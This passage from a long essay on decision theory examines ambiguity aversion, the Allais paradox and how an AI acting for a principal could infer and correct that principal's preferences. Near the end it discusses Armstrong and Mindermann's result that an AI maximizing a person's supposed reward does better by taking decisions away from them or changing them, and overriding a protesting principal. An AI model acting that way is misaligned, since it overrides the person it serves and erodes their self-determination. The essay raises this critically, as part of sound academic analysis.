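An AI that makes many decisions for the same person therefore has to evaluate that person's uncertain prospects together. With the wider set, a bet on black is worth nothing, and so is a bet on yellow, but the two together are a bet on black or yellow, which is worth 0.67. An AI that scored each bet separately would refuse to pay a cent for either, and so would miss a two-thirds chance of $100 for two cents.

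The same kind of hedging explains which part of independence the theory gives up. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, give the example of a person who knows nothing about which of two states will occur. Act f pays 1 in one state and 0 in the other, and act g does the reverse. The person has no reason to favour either act, so is indifferent between them. An even mixture of f and g gives half in both states and so involves no ambiguity, but mixing f with itself just gives f. Independence requires indifference between these two mixtures, though the person may sensibly prefer the first.

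Mixing an act with something that is the same in every state offers no such hedge, so Gilboa and Schmeidler keep independence only for mixtures of that kind, a condition they call certainty-independence. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which says that a mixture of two equally good acts is never worse than either, and keep completeness, transitivity, continuity and a dominance condition. In their framework, acts pay lotteries with known odds, and an act that pays the same lottery in every state is equivalent to that lottery. For such acts certainty-independence is ordinary independence, so the utility follows from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

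Preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility u and set C represent them by the maxmin rule. The utility is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. C is also unique if it is closed and convex (it includes its limits and every average of its members) and the person isn't indifferent among all acts.

### Weights on events, and probabilities of probabilities

Schmeidler had already developed a theory that replaces the probability with a capacity. A capacity v gives an impossible event 0 and a certain event 1, and never gives an event less than it gives a part of that event, but its values need not add up. If Eᵢ is the event of getting outcome xᵢ or something better, an act is worth

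V = u(x₁) + [u(x₂) − u(x₁)]v(E₂) + … + [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]v(Eₙ).

This is the rank-dependent formula with v(Eᵢ) in place of a weighted probability. Theorists call it Choquet expected utility, after the mathematician Gustave Choquet. For the urn, one capacity that works assigns 0 to black, 0 to yellow, 2/3 to "black or yellow", 1/3 to red, and 1/3 to "red or yellow". The bets then have the same values as in the table's column for 0 to 60 black balls.

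The two theories agree here because this capacity is convex, which means that v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) is never less than v(A) + v(B). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Schmeidler's proof that with a convex capacity the theory is a special case of maxmin. The set C then contains every probability function that gives each event at least its capacity. Maxmin can also represent knowledge that lower limits do not capture, such as a known ratio between two probabilities. A capacity that isn't convex can represent a person who seeks ambiguity.

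An AI could measure a capacity v quite directly. If the principal obeys independence for known odds, v(E) is the known chance of winning that the principal finds exactly as good as a bet on E. So the capacity is unique, and the utility is cardinal as before.

Maxmin is an extreme rule because it ignores everything except the worst case. A softer version, α-maxmin, gives the worst expected utility a weight of α and the best a weight of 1 − α. Suppose a principal thinks that anything from 0 to 60 black balls is possible, and has α = 2/3. A bet on black is worth 1/3 × 2/3 = 0.22, and a bet on red or yellow is worth 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1 = 0.56, as in the table's last column. This principal ranks every possible bet on the urn exactly as does someone who is sure there are 20 to 40 black balls and looks only at the worst case. The first principal knows less and is less cautious, but an AI can't tell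 from their bets on the urn which of the two it is serving. This makes the AI's task harder under α-maxmin, and the uniqueness results can conceal the difficulty.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set out to separate the two things. Their rule gives each candidate P a probability μ(P) of being the right one, and values an act at

V(f) = Σ μ(P)φ(Σ P(s)u(f(s))).

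The inner sum is an ordinary expected utility, and φ is applied to it as a utility function is applied to money. If φ flattens out as it rises, bad candidates count for more than equally likely good ones, and the person is averse to ambiguity. μ represents the person's uncertainty, and φ represents their attitude to it.

Suppose the principal thinks the 60 unknown balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and φ is the square root. A bet on black has an expected utility of 2/3 if they are black and 0 if they are yellow. The square roots average 0.41, so the bet is as good as a known 17% chance of winning. By the same calculation, a bet on red or yellow is as good as a known 62% chance. The principal therefore prefers red, at 33%, to black, and prefers black or yellow, at 67%, to red or yellow. These are Ellsberg's choices. If φ were a straight line, the principal would be indifferent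 in both pairs, and as φ becomes more sharply curved, the rule approaches maxmin.

Here too, choices between bets with known odds determine u. Choices between bets on the urn's composition, such as one that pays $100 if the urn holds no black balls, would then reveal μ, and φ up to the choice of its zero and unit. The economist Larry Epstein used thought experiments like Ellsberg's to argue in 2010 that the separation does not really work. Klibanoff and his co-authors replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that the model handles Epstein's cases naturally, and better than maxmin does.

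### What people do with unknown odds

Experiments since the 1960s have generally confirmed that most people prefer known odds in bets like Ellsberg's, where they stand to gain and have a reasonable chance of winning. The preference is much less regular in other bets. Some studies find that most people prefer unknown odds when they face losses. People also often prefer unknown odds when a gain is unlikely, for example when the known urn offers only one chance in ten. This pattern resembles the fourfold pattern that Tversky and Kahneman found for known probabilities. It counts against maxmin as a description of people in general, because a maxmin principal never likes ambiguity.

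Craig Fox and Amos Tversky reported in 1995 that people show ambiguity aversion when they compare a vague bet with a clear one, but not when they value the vague bet on its own. An AI that asked its principal about one vague bet at a time might therefore find no aversion in someone who shows a lot of it when comparing bets directly.

Other experiments test whether people are reacting to missing information. An experimenter can set the number of red balls in a 100-ball urn by a draw in which every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A bet on red is then a compound lottery (a lottery over lotteries) with a known one-half chance of winning. Someone who dislikes this bet as much as a bet on an urn of unknown composition can't be objecting to unknown probabilities, because the compound lottery has none. They may just not be combining the probabilities of the two stages.

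Halevy's *Ellsberg Revisited* (2007) extended Ellsberg's experiment to include compound lotteries and found that subjects' attitudes to ambiguity and to compound lotteries were tightly associated. The subjects fell into three main groups. One treated compound lotteries as equivalent to simple ones and was neutral to ambiguity, as expected utility requires. The other two departed from expected utility in different ways, each matching a different theory, but the two attitudes were associated in both groups.

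Later experiments have weakened the association between ambiguity aversion and failing to treat compound lotteries as equivalent to simple ones. If it held generally, ambiguity aversion would look a lot like a failure of arithmetic. Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido, in *Experiments on compound risk in relation to simple risk and to ambiguity*, found that most of their ambiguity-neutral subjects did not treat the two kinds of lottery as equivalent. Among all the subjects who did, almost a quarter were not neutral to ambiguity, and all of these came from the more quantitatively sophisticated part of the subject pool. They could evidently do the multiplication, so their attitude to the unknown urn must have had another source.

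*Ellsberg Re-revisited* (2016), an experiment with students and policy makers, again found that attitudes to ambiguity and to compound uncertainty were closely related. But the relation was much stronger when the second layer of uncertainty was subjective than when it had objective probabilities. Most subjects combined the objective probabilities correctly when they were simple enough. Overall, the evidence suggests that calculation errors explain some people's Ellsberg choices but not others'. An AI could tell whether they explain its principal's choices by offering a compound lottery alongside the ambiguous one.

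### The dispute over whether the caution is rational

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, defend people who decline to name a probability. Their example is a university talk titled "Cydophines and Abordites", whose audience doesn't know whether the words refer to enzymes, grammatical structures or algebraic groups. Suppose the listeners are asked for the probability that all cydophines are abordites. One half is hard to justify as a neutral answer, because the same reasoning gives one half for semi-cydophines and for super-abordites, and there are other ways of dividing up the possibilities. Any number is logically consistent, but the three writers think it irrational to pick one arbitrarily and then insist that it is the probability.

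Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler apply this to a health official deciding whether to add a vaccine to the standard package for newborns. The vaccine prevents deaths from a virus but also causes some deaths, and nobody knows either rate. If the best decision depends on the rates, the official can hardly defend it to bereaved parents by citing a number chosen only to satisfy Savage's axioms. The official could fall back on a default, such as common medical practice, or use maxmin to guard against the worst case. They admit that neither is perfectly rational, since defaults encourage a bias towards the status quo and maxmin violates the sure-thing principle. They treat coherence among choices and justification by evidence as separate demands of rationality. For example, a person who is certain that smoking is harmless can still satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

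Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein reply that the caution looks reasonable only because Ellsberg's subjects choose once and get no new information. They made the case in a 2008 draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, and published it as *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009). They use Gilboa and Schmeidler's test of rationality, under which a choice is rational if the person does not regret it after seeing it analysed. They think people would be embarrassed by their Ellsberg choices if they saw what those choices lead to when information arrives.

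In one of their examples, the principal can bet now on either "red or yellow" or "black or yellow". The principal can also wait to hear whether the ball is yellow, collect $100 if it is, and otherwise bet on red or black. Waiting costs nothing and rules out no strategy. With the set that runs from 0 to 60 black balls, the best plan is "black or yellow", worth 0.67. But if the principal waits and hears "not yellow", the probability of red is (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which lies between 1/3 and 1. A bet on red is then worth 1/3 and a bet on black 0, so the principal switches to red. At the outset, waiting therefore amounts to a bet on "red or yellow", worth only 0.33, and a principal who foresees this refuses the free information.

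The principal could avoid the problem by sticking to whatever plan looked best at the outset, but then sunk costs affect the choice. Suppose yellow pays $100 only if the principal has paid a fee beforehand. With the fee paid, the best plan is to bet on black if the ball turns out not to be yellow. Without the fee, the best plan is to bet on red. Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the remaining bets are identical in both cases, yet the principal's choice depends on whether the fee was paid.

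Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts the calculations but disputes that they are embarrassing. Savage's sure-thing principle guarantees both that a person will carry out the plan that looked best at the start and that choices depend only on what can still happen. Someone who makes Ellsberg's choices has to give up at least part of one of these guarantees, and Siniscalchi sees no rule of rationality that forbids this. The principal in the first example objects to losing the commitment to bet on black, not to the information itself. If they could hear the report and still bind themselves to that bet, they would be indifferent between waiting and betting now.

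This answers the charge of information aversion well, especially for someone with an AI to act for them. The AI can hear the report and carry out the plan, which supplies the commitment the person lacked. The sunk-cost example is harder to dismiss, because an AI that kept to the original plan would bet differently in two situations that now offer the same prospects. Siniscalchi, too, has some misgivings about theories that allow this.

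Al-Najjar and Weinstein also explain why people might make the choices by mistake. In ordinary life, the person offering a bet may know or control the odds, so avoiding vague bets is a sensible habit. People carry the habit into experiments where nobody can manipulate the urn. This explanation is plausible for some subjects, but it does not apply to the vaccine case, where nobody is manipulating anything and there is no good basis for a probability.

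### When the AI knows more than the principal

All these theories describe a person's choices given that person's own information, but an AI often has more information than its principal. Suppose the AI has watched 10,000 draws from Ellsberg's urn, with the ball returned each time, and 40% were black. A bet on black has about a 40% chance of winning, against 33% for red, but the principal, who has seen no draws, still prefers red.

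The AI should bet on black. The principal preferred red only because the chance of black could have been anything from 0 to two thirds. Once the chance is known, the maxmin set shrinks to a single probability, the capacity becomes that probability, and μ puts all its weight on one candidate. The principal's utility then ranks black above red under all three theories. The principal's ambiguity aversion gives the AI no reason to choose red, because the AI knows the chance of black.

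Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues call a choice objectively rational if the person can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others can't convince the person that it is wrong. In their model, one option is objectively better than another if it has higher expected utility under every probability in the set. When the ranking depends on which probability is used, the person chooses by maxmin, with the same utility and the same set. On the principal's evidence, neither red nor black is objectively better, and the cautious choice is red. On the AI's evidence, black is objectively better, and the AI can show the principal the record of draws.

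Most estimates are not as good as that one. An AI can produce a probability for anything, including whether all cydophines are abordites, and the argument against arbitrary numbers applies to an AI's numbers as much as to a health official's. If the AI's best models of the vaccine disagree and the data cannot decide between them, the AI has a set of probabilities too. Averaging the models with arbitrary weights and presenting the result as knowledge would then be a mistake. The principal's caution still applies, but to the range that the AI's evidence leaves open, which is narrower than the one the principal started with. Anything the principal knows that the AI doesn't should narrow the range further.

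So the information should come from both, and the attitude from the principal. In practice, the AI may not be able to separate the two. The principal who is sure of 20 to 40 black balls and looks only at the worst case ranks every bet on the urn the same way as the one who thinks anything from 0 to 60 is possible and has α = 2/3. Suppose the AI then learns that at least 25 balls are black. The first principal's range becomes 25 to 40, so a bet on black is worth 25/90, or 0.28, and red is still better. The second principal's range becomes 25 to 60, so a bet on black is worth 2/3 × 0.28 + 1/3 × 0.67 = 0.41, and black is now better. An AI that had learned only from their bets could not tell which principal it was acting for, and would have to ask what they knew about the urn. The smooth model would help here because it separates μ from φ, so the AI could update μ and leave φ unchanged.

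The principal may also have reason to doubt the reliability of the AI's estimate, since someone else built the system and might gain from certain choices. Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard wariness as a rational strategy when another party can manipulate the odds, and a principal could reasonably be wary of a reported 40% for the same reason. The health official has a different problem, because an estimate that the AI can't explain is of little use in answering the parents. In both cases the evidence behind the estimate matters as much as the number, so the AI has a strong reason to disclose that evidence before acting on the estimate.

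Better information does nothing for Allais's problems. The example principal knew every probability from the start and still preferred A to B.

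## The view that the choices are errors to be corrected

The oldest defence of expected utility treats the example principal's choices as a mistake. The principal prefers A to B and D to C, but no utility function allows both preferences, so the principal must give up at least one. On this view, the principal would agree after some thought, and an AI should act on what they would choose without the mistake.

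### Savage's change of mind

Savage is the best-known person to have changed his mind in this way. He gave Allais's answers in 1952. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, retell the account he published in 1954, with prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. Savage admitted that both choices still attracted him. But he had proposed his axioms as a standard for rational choice and found it intolerable to hold two preferences that together contradicted them.

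So Savage rewrote the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, as in the table that introduced options A to D. In both pairs, the choice affects the prize only if one of tickets 1 to 11 is drawn, and on those tickets both pairs offer the same choice between a sure $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. Savage preferred the sure $500,000, so he stayed with A, switched from D to C, and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

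The rewriting shows something the original wording hides, without adding information or outside values. For the example principal, $1 million on ticket 1 adds far more value in the first pair than in the second. The difference comes entirely from what tickets 12 to 100 pay, even though none of those tickets has been drawn if ticket 1 comes up. A principal who had never noticed this might well be glad that an AI pointed it out before any money was at stake.

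Few people dispute that some choices are errors. Infante and his co-authors mention households that, faced with complicated energy tariffs, often fail to pick the cheapest supplier of an identical product. Nobody concludes that these households like paying more, so an AI that switched them to the cheaper tariff would be doing what they wanted. Defenders of expected utility regard the Allais choices as the same kind of error.

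### Recovering the utility beneath the answers

Savage could revise his own preferences, but a physician treating an unconscious patient can't ask for a revision and may have only the patient's answers to an old survey, some of which contradict one another. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, propose a correction for such cases, using prospect theory to describe how people answer and expected utility to decide what to do.

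1. The analyst fits prospect theory to the answers, which separates the person's utility from their probability weighting and loss aversion.
2. The analyst removes the weighting and the loss aversion, so that 10% counts as 10% and a loss counts the same as an equal gain.
3. The analyst picks the option with the highest expected value of the utility that remains.

In the standard gamble, the example principal names a 70.7% chance of $5 million as equal in value to a sure $1 million. Correcting for the principal's squared probability weights lowers the utility of $1 million from 0.71 to 0.5 of the utility of $5 million. This correction makes the AI disagree with its principal more often. If offered a 60% chance of $5 million in place of a sure $1 million, the principal would decline, as would an AI using 0.71, but an AI using 0.5 would accept and leave the principal with a 40% chance of getting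 nothing. Defenders of the correction think the AI should accept, because they see the 0.71 as containing a distortion that the AI has no reason to reproduce.

Real people also show loss aversion, which the example principal lacks. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker supposed that people measure gains and losses from whichever outcome the question holds fixed. In a standard gamble that is the sure million, so winning is a gain and ending up with nothing is a loss. Let u be the utility of $1 million on a scale from 0 to 1. At the chance p that makes the person indifferent, the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

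w⁺(p)(1 − u) = λw⁻(1 − p)u,

and therefore

u = w⁺(p) / [w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p)].

With Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, someone who names 70.7% has w⁺ = 0.54, w⁻ = 0.32 and λ = 2.25, which gives a utility of 0.43.

The AI could instead have fixed the gamble and asked for its certainty equivalent. People then seem to measure from the worst outcome, so no outcome counts as a loss and loss aversion has no effect. The same person would name $1 million as the certainty equivalent of a 51% chance of $5 million, since w⁺(0.51) is also 0.43. If the AI assumes expected utility, it infers a utility for $1 million of 0.71 from the first answer and 0.51 from the second. After the correction, both answers give 0.43.

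Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker set out to remove this kind of discrepancy in an experiment that used lengths of life instead of money. Their analysis covered 48 people. Each answered a series of trade-off questions, gave certainty equivalents for gambles with a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% chance of the better outcome, and answered five standard gambles. Half did the standard gambles before the certainty equivalents, and half did them after. The two methods gave different results when the answers were interpreted using expected utility, and the correction removed the difference.

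That is good evidence that the correction captures something systematic in how people answer, but weaker evidence that the corrected number is what any particular person wants, since two methods can agree on a wrong number. The correction also relied on typical values for weighting and loss aversion, and people vary widely. Participants accepted anywhere from 4 to 25 sure years of life in place of an even chance at the longer life. A physician with one old survey may have to use typical values, but an AI that has known its principal for years should estimate that principal's own weighting and loss aversion.

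A later test found that the correction helps with only some methods of measuring utility. Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2007), in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement Under Risk*, cite an earlier study in which the utility of a single health state ranged from 0.48 to 0.80 under expected utility, depending on the method. They compared five methods, three that set a sure outcome against a gamble and two that set one gamble against another. Prospect theory improved on expected utility for the first three, though it did not explain all the data. Expected utility was already consistent for the other two, and the correction added nothing.

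### Which of the two choices was the error

Expected utility rules out choosing A with D, but it permits A with C and B with D. Savage's reflection and the 2001 correction can lead the same person to different permitted pairs.

A person with Tversky and Kahneman's median weighting function for gains, for whom $1 million has 0.8 of the utility of $5 million, chooses A and D. Asked Savage's question, they keep the sure million, because they value ten chances in eleven of $5 million at only 0.72 on the same scale. If they reason as Savage did, they conclude that D was the error and switch to A and C. The correction instead keeps the utility of 0.8 and drops the weighting. Since 0.8 is below 10/11, expected utility then recommends B and D, so A was the error.

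Someone who favours the correction could reply that Savage picked the wrong question to settle the matter, and should have trusted his choice between C and D instead. The question he picked sets a sure thing against a gamble, and the 2007 experiment suggests that such comparisons are where people depart from expected utility. This is a reasonable argument about where the departure occurs, but it doesn't show that the departure is a mistake, because someone who values certainty for its own sake would depart from expected utility in the same comparisons.

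### Is there a rational chooser underneath?

Infante and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for the error. They argue that correcting people's choices assumes each person is an inner rational agent, with complete and consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that distorts what the agent wants. Nobody has found such an agent. Psychologists distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, but it doesn't follow that slow thinking alone would produce preferences that obey the axioms.

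They illustrate this with Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also perfect information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control. If the reasons for cake and for fruit don't settle which is better, SuperReasoner makes no reasoning error by following the same inclination as Joe. He could force himself to form a fixed preference, but it would be arbitrary, and there is little sense in which Joe had it all along.

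In the Allais case, the objection is that nobody can identify the faulty step. A person who chooses A and D behaves as if they had the probabilities wrong, but they don't. Someone who has just heard that the chance of winning nothing is 1% will say 1% if asked. The weighting function could represent a mistake only if the person had tried to calculate expected utilities and used the wrong numbers. Infante and his co-authors find it implausible that people reason this way. Savage's question about the sure $500,000 added a third preference to the two that already conflicted, and he let the new one decide because he felt surer of it. Infante and his co-authors don't object to that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct way to resolve the conflict.

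One reply drops the claim to have discovered people's true preferences. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker conceded that the existence of such preferences is controversial, and defended their assumptions as the best available when somebody has to decide using rough, quickly gathered data. Infante and his co-authors accept a version of this, which they call regularisation. In their view, a physician may adjust a patient's answers to fit expected utility, much as an economist whose model gives every worker one home must pick one address for a worker who has two. The physician should not then claim to have discovered what the patient really wanted.

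Another reply still treats the choices as errors but drops the inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* distinguishes procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether the person's attitudes fit together. Correcting the choices then requires only a standard of coherence and some idea of which attitudes to change to meet it. This answers the psychological objection but not the uniqueness objection, because choosing A and C is as coherent as choosing B and D. The AI would still need a reason to prefer one correction to the other.

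### Telling preferences from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more general objection. They divide a person into a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill and biases. They assume that the AI observes only behaviour, but can predict what the person would do in every situation.

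The first part of the proof shows that behaviour alone rules out no reward function. Any reward function fits the person's actual behaviour perfectly if it is paired with a planner that produces that behaviour whatever reward it receives. The following accounts of the example principal all predict the same choices.

| What the principal wants | How the principal chooses |
|---|---|
| The highest expected utility, with utilities 0, 1 and 2 | Badly, by squaring the probabilities |
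| The highest rank-dependent value, with the same utilities and squared weights | Without error |
| The lowest rank-dependent value | As badly as possible, every time |
| To make exactly the choices they do make | Without error |
| Nothing | By fixed habit |

The first two rows represent the two sides of the dispute over Allais. They differ only in whether the squaring is an error or part of what the principal wants. Both use the same utilities and weighting function, so no further choice between lotteries could distinguish them. Abdellaoui's proof that 0, 1 and 2 are the only utilities that fit doesn't distinguish them either, because it applies equally to both.

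Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory, as scientists often do when several fit the data equally well, doesn't rule out the last three rows, absurd as they look. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Running the planner on the reward generates the behaviour for any pair that fits, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The last two rows need little more than a program for the behaviour and a few extra instructions, so they are close to the minimum. The third row is the second with two minus signs added, so simplicity can't even distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. A sensible account of a real person has to specify each bias and its strength, so it is probably longer. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step without proving it, and the rest holds only for programming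 languages that weren't designed to favour one answer.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem to show that if an AI can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, under some reward function it loses at least half of the most it could lose.

People nevertheless judge one another's mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions they did not get from observation, which the paper calls normative assumptions, and that an AI needs some too. For the energy tariffs, it's enough to assume that people would rather pay less for the same thing. An AI could also assume that people come close to choosing what is best for them, or that a person who calmly says "that was a mistake" is usually right. It may also help to examine how a person reaches a choice. In one of the paper's examples, Alice stays in a hand of poker. She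 may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his manner that he has the better hand. Both procedures lead to the same move, but someone who read them as programs could tell them apart, provided the programs' labels mean what they seem to mean.

So the theorem is no reason to give up on identifying errors, but it does show what the 2001 correction assumes. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker break the tie between the first two rows by assuming that expected utility is the right standard, which is what Allais disputed. Savage's tickets rest on the weaker assumption that the principal's considered verdict counts for more than their first reaction. That may be enough for a principal who gives the same verdict as Savage.

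### When the principal protests

Suppose the AI is about to choose B, and the example principal tells it to take A. Under the corrected utilities, B is worth 1.09 and A is worth 1, so obeying would leave the principal worse off by 0.09, or 9% of the value of a million dollars.

An AI that followed Savage would show the principal the tickets and ask whether the payout on tickets 12 to 100 ought to matter. If the principal said no, the two of them could decide what tickets 1 to 11 are worth, and the AI would act on the answer. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker also prefer that clients reconsider their inconsistent answers face to face. They recommend the correction only where that is impossible, so their recommendation does not cover a principal who is available and objecting.

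The hard case for this view is a principal who has looked at the tickets, understood them and still wants A. Savage allowed for this when he wrote that a person who has tentatively accepted a theory must decide by reflection whether to follow it or keep their first impression. An AI that left that decision to the principal would choose A.

An AI that simply maximized the corrected utility would choose B. The protest would give it no reason to doubt the correction, because it would expect a person who squares probabilities to object to B. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is less than fully rational, an AI that maximizes the person's supposed reward does better by taking the decision away from them, or by changing them until they choose as it would. Their formal test for manipulation doesn't flag this case because it only flags behaviour that serves the person's reward badly,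 and they acknowledge that the formalism leaves out mental integrity and self-determination. If the squaring was part of what the principal wanted, the reward is wrong, but the AI will override them just as confidently.

Someone can hold that Allais's choices are errors without accepting any of this, because the principal may be entitled to choose A even if it is a mistake. A person may know that their choices are inconsistent, as Infante and his co-authors point out, and still want whoever acts for them to respect those choices.

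## The view that the outcomes have been described too coarsely

A principal may still want A after studying the tickets because, if they chose B and drew ticket 1, they would have thrown away a sure million. If they chose D and won nothing, they would probably have won nothing with C too. The table of tickets lists both results as "nothing", and many philosophers think the contradiction arises because the table leaves out this difference. On their view, the principal cares about more than money, and A and D maximize expected utility once the outcomes include everything the principal cares about.

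### Finer outcomes that fit both choices

The simplest version splits "nothing" in two. Keep the utilities of 0, 1 and 2, and let winning nothing after turning down a sure million have a utility of −r. Option B is then worth

0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1 − 0.01r = 1.09 − 0.01r,

which is less than A's value of 1 if r is more than 9. C and D involve no sure million, so they keep their values of 0.11 and 0.20. With r = 10, someone who maximizes expected utility chooses A and D.

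This regret penalty makes losing the sure million ten times as bad as winning it would be good. A person who felt that way would turn down even a 91% chance of $5 million to keep the sure million. The example principal accepts any chance above about 71%, so the same penalty can't account for their other choices. A smaller penalty is enough for someone whose utility levels off faster as the amount of money grows. If $1 million has 90% of the utility of $5 million, the penalty need only be a little over a tenth of the utility of $5 million.

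*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin 2021) finds a deeper problem with regret. Someone who chooses D and draws ticket 1 would have won $1 million with C, so they have something to regret too. Someone who chooses A and draws one of tickets 2 to 11 has missed $5 million. If the principal compares the options ticket by ticket, the regrets in the first pair are identical to those in the second, because tickets 12 to 100 never produce any. A theory that works this way recommends A with C or B with D, but not A with D. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden derived Allais's choices from regret, but only by assuming that each option has its own separate draw.

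Disappointment works better than regret. It compares a result with what the same option might have paid, not with what another option would have paid. Suppose that, for each better prize in the same lottery, an outcome loses utility equal to the chance of that prize times the difference in utility. Winning nothing in B then has a utility of 0 − (0.10 × 2 + 0.89 × 1) = −1.09, and winning $1 million in B has a utility of 1 − 0.10 × (2 − 1) = 0.90.

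| Option | Utility of $5 million | Utility of $1 million | Utility of nothing | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | – | 1 |
| B | 2 | 0.90 | −1.09 | 0.9901 |
| C | – | 1 | −0.11 | 0.0121 |
| D | 2 | – | −0.20 | 0.02 |

The last column necessarily matches the rank-dependent values of the four options. If a lottery has a chance p of reaching some level, two independent plays have a chance p² of both reaching it. The example principal therefore values a lottery at the average utility of the worse of two plays. That average equals the lottery's ordinary expected utility minus the average amount by which a second play would beat the first, which is the disappointment in the table. So a principal who squares probabilities makes the same choices among money lotteries as one who uses the probabilities correctly but minds disappointment.

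Baccelli and Mongin get a similar result from the economist David Bell's theory of disappointment, but they don't think it rescues expected utility. The theory makes the value of drawing ticket 1 depend on what tickets 12 to 100 pay, which the sure-thing principle was supposed to rule out. A defender can answer that the principle still holds for the finer outcomes, but it holds only because changing the prize on tickets 12 to 100 now changes the outcomes on the other tickets too, so the principle no longer applies to Allais's two pairs. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay, starts from much the same intuition about the lost million and concludes that the independence axiom should be dropped.

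### What belongs in an outcome

The philosopher John Broome accepts that something that never happens can't affect the value of something that does. He thinks the Allais choices are consistent with this, because the chooser's regret does happen and so belongs in the description of the outcome.

Richard Pettigrew took the idea further in 2015, in reply to Buchak, who regards the weighting function as a rational attitude to risk, separate from utility. Schwarz reports in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes* that Pettigrew showed how to restate Buchak's theory by keeping the ordinary expected-utility rule and constraining the utility function instead. The outcomes then have to include facts about the gamble that produced them.

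Multiplying each prize's utility by its rank-dependent weight and dividing by its probability turns any rank-dependent total into an expected utility. In option B, $5 million has a probability of 0.10 but a weight of only 0.01, so its utility drops from 2 to 0.2. The utility of $1 million rises from 1 to 1.09, and B's expected utility is again 0.9901. But these utilities imply that someone who has just won $5 million values it at less than a fifth of the $1 million they could have won instead. Counting disappointment as part of the outcome gives the same total with utilities that a person might recognize as their own. Since any weighting function can be built into the utilities, doing so is weak evidence that the resulting numbers represent what the person cares about.

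Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, think it isn't enough to attach the words "with regret" to an outcome. They want the theory to show what it is about the choice that makes the outcome worse. They start from a theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which people assign desirabilities to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each would be if it were true. Bradley and Stefánsson let each of these ways include what would have happened under other suppositions, along with what does happen. They can then compare two situations:

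- The principal gambled and won nothing, and the other option would not have guaranteed a prize.
- The principal gambled and won nothing, and the other option would have guaranteed a prize.

The Allais chooser finds the second situation worse, although the actual events are the same in both.

This account also covers a puzzle due to the economist Peter Diamond. Ann and Bob have equal claims to a single kidney, and many people would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either of them outright. If all that matters is who gets the kidney, the toss can't be better than both alternatives, because its value is an average of theirs. But the outcome in which Bob gets the kidney may be better if Ann would have got it had the coin landed the other way. Broome has to explain the Allais choices by regret and the coin toss by fairness, whereas Bradley and Stefánsson explain both by the value of what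 could have been. They admit that they don't explain why people care about what could have been.

They also deny that their chooser maximizes expected utility. In their strict sense of the term, expected utility requires that the value of what happens not depend on what would have happened otherwise. It also requires that the actual facts carry no information about what would have happened, which is implausible. For example, someone who knows that one of two boxes holds a prize, and finds the first empty, knows what they would have found in the second. For an AI, whether the method counts as maximizing expected utility matters less than the method itself, which still assigns a number to each whole situation and averages by probability.

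In *What is risk aversion?* (2017), the same two philosophers add chances to the things a person can value for their own sake. A person might care what chance they had of winning even after learning whether they won. This extends the account to ambiguity. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails. Someone may be equally confident of winning a bet on heads with either coin. But the fair coin gives them a one-half chance of winning, while the other gives them a chance of either one or zero. If they value those chances for their own sake, they can reasonably pay more for the bet on the fair coin.

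### Does the axiom still forbid anything?

If winning nothing after missing out on a million can count as a different outcome from just winning nothing, then winning a million on a Tuesday can count as a different outcome from winning it on a Monday. Someone who chose A on Mondays and B on Tuesdays would then satisfy independence, and so would anyone else, whatever they chose. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa complained in 1968 that under this strategy "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky wrote in 1975 that without limits on how to interpret outcomes, the theory becomes empty both as a description of people and as advice to them.

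Broome replies with the example of Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering, mountaineering to staying home, and staying home to Rome. Maurice thinks it cowardly to stay home when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. He can therefore treat the two ways of staying home as different outcomes, which removes the apparent cycle. Broome allows this distinction only if it is rational to prefer one of them to the other. Rationality presumably requires indifference between a million on Monday and a million on Tuesday, other things being equal, so those count as one outcome and independence applies again.

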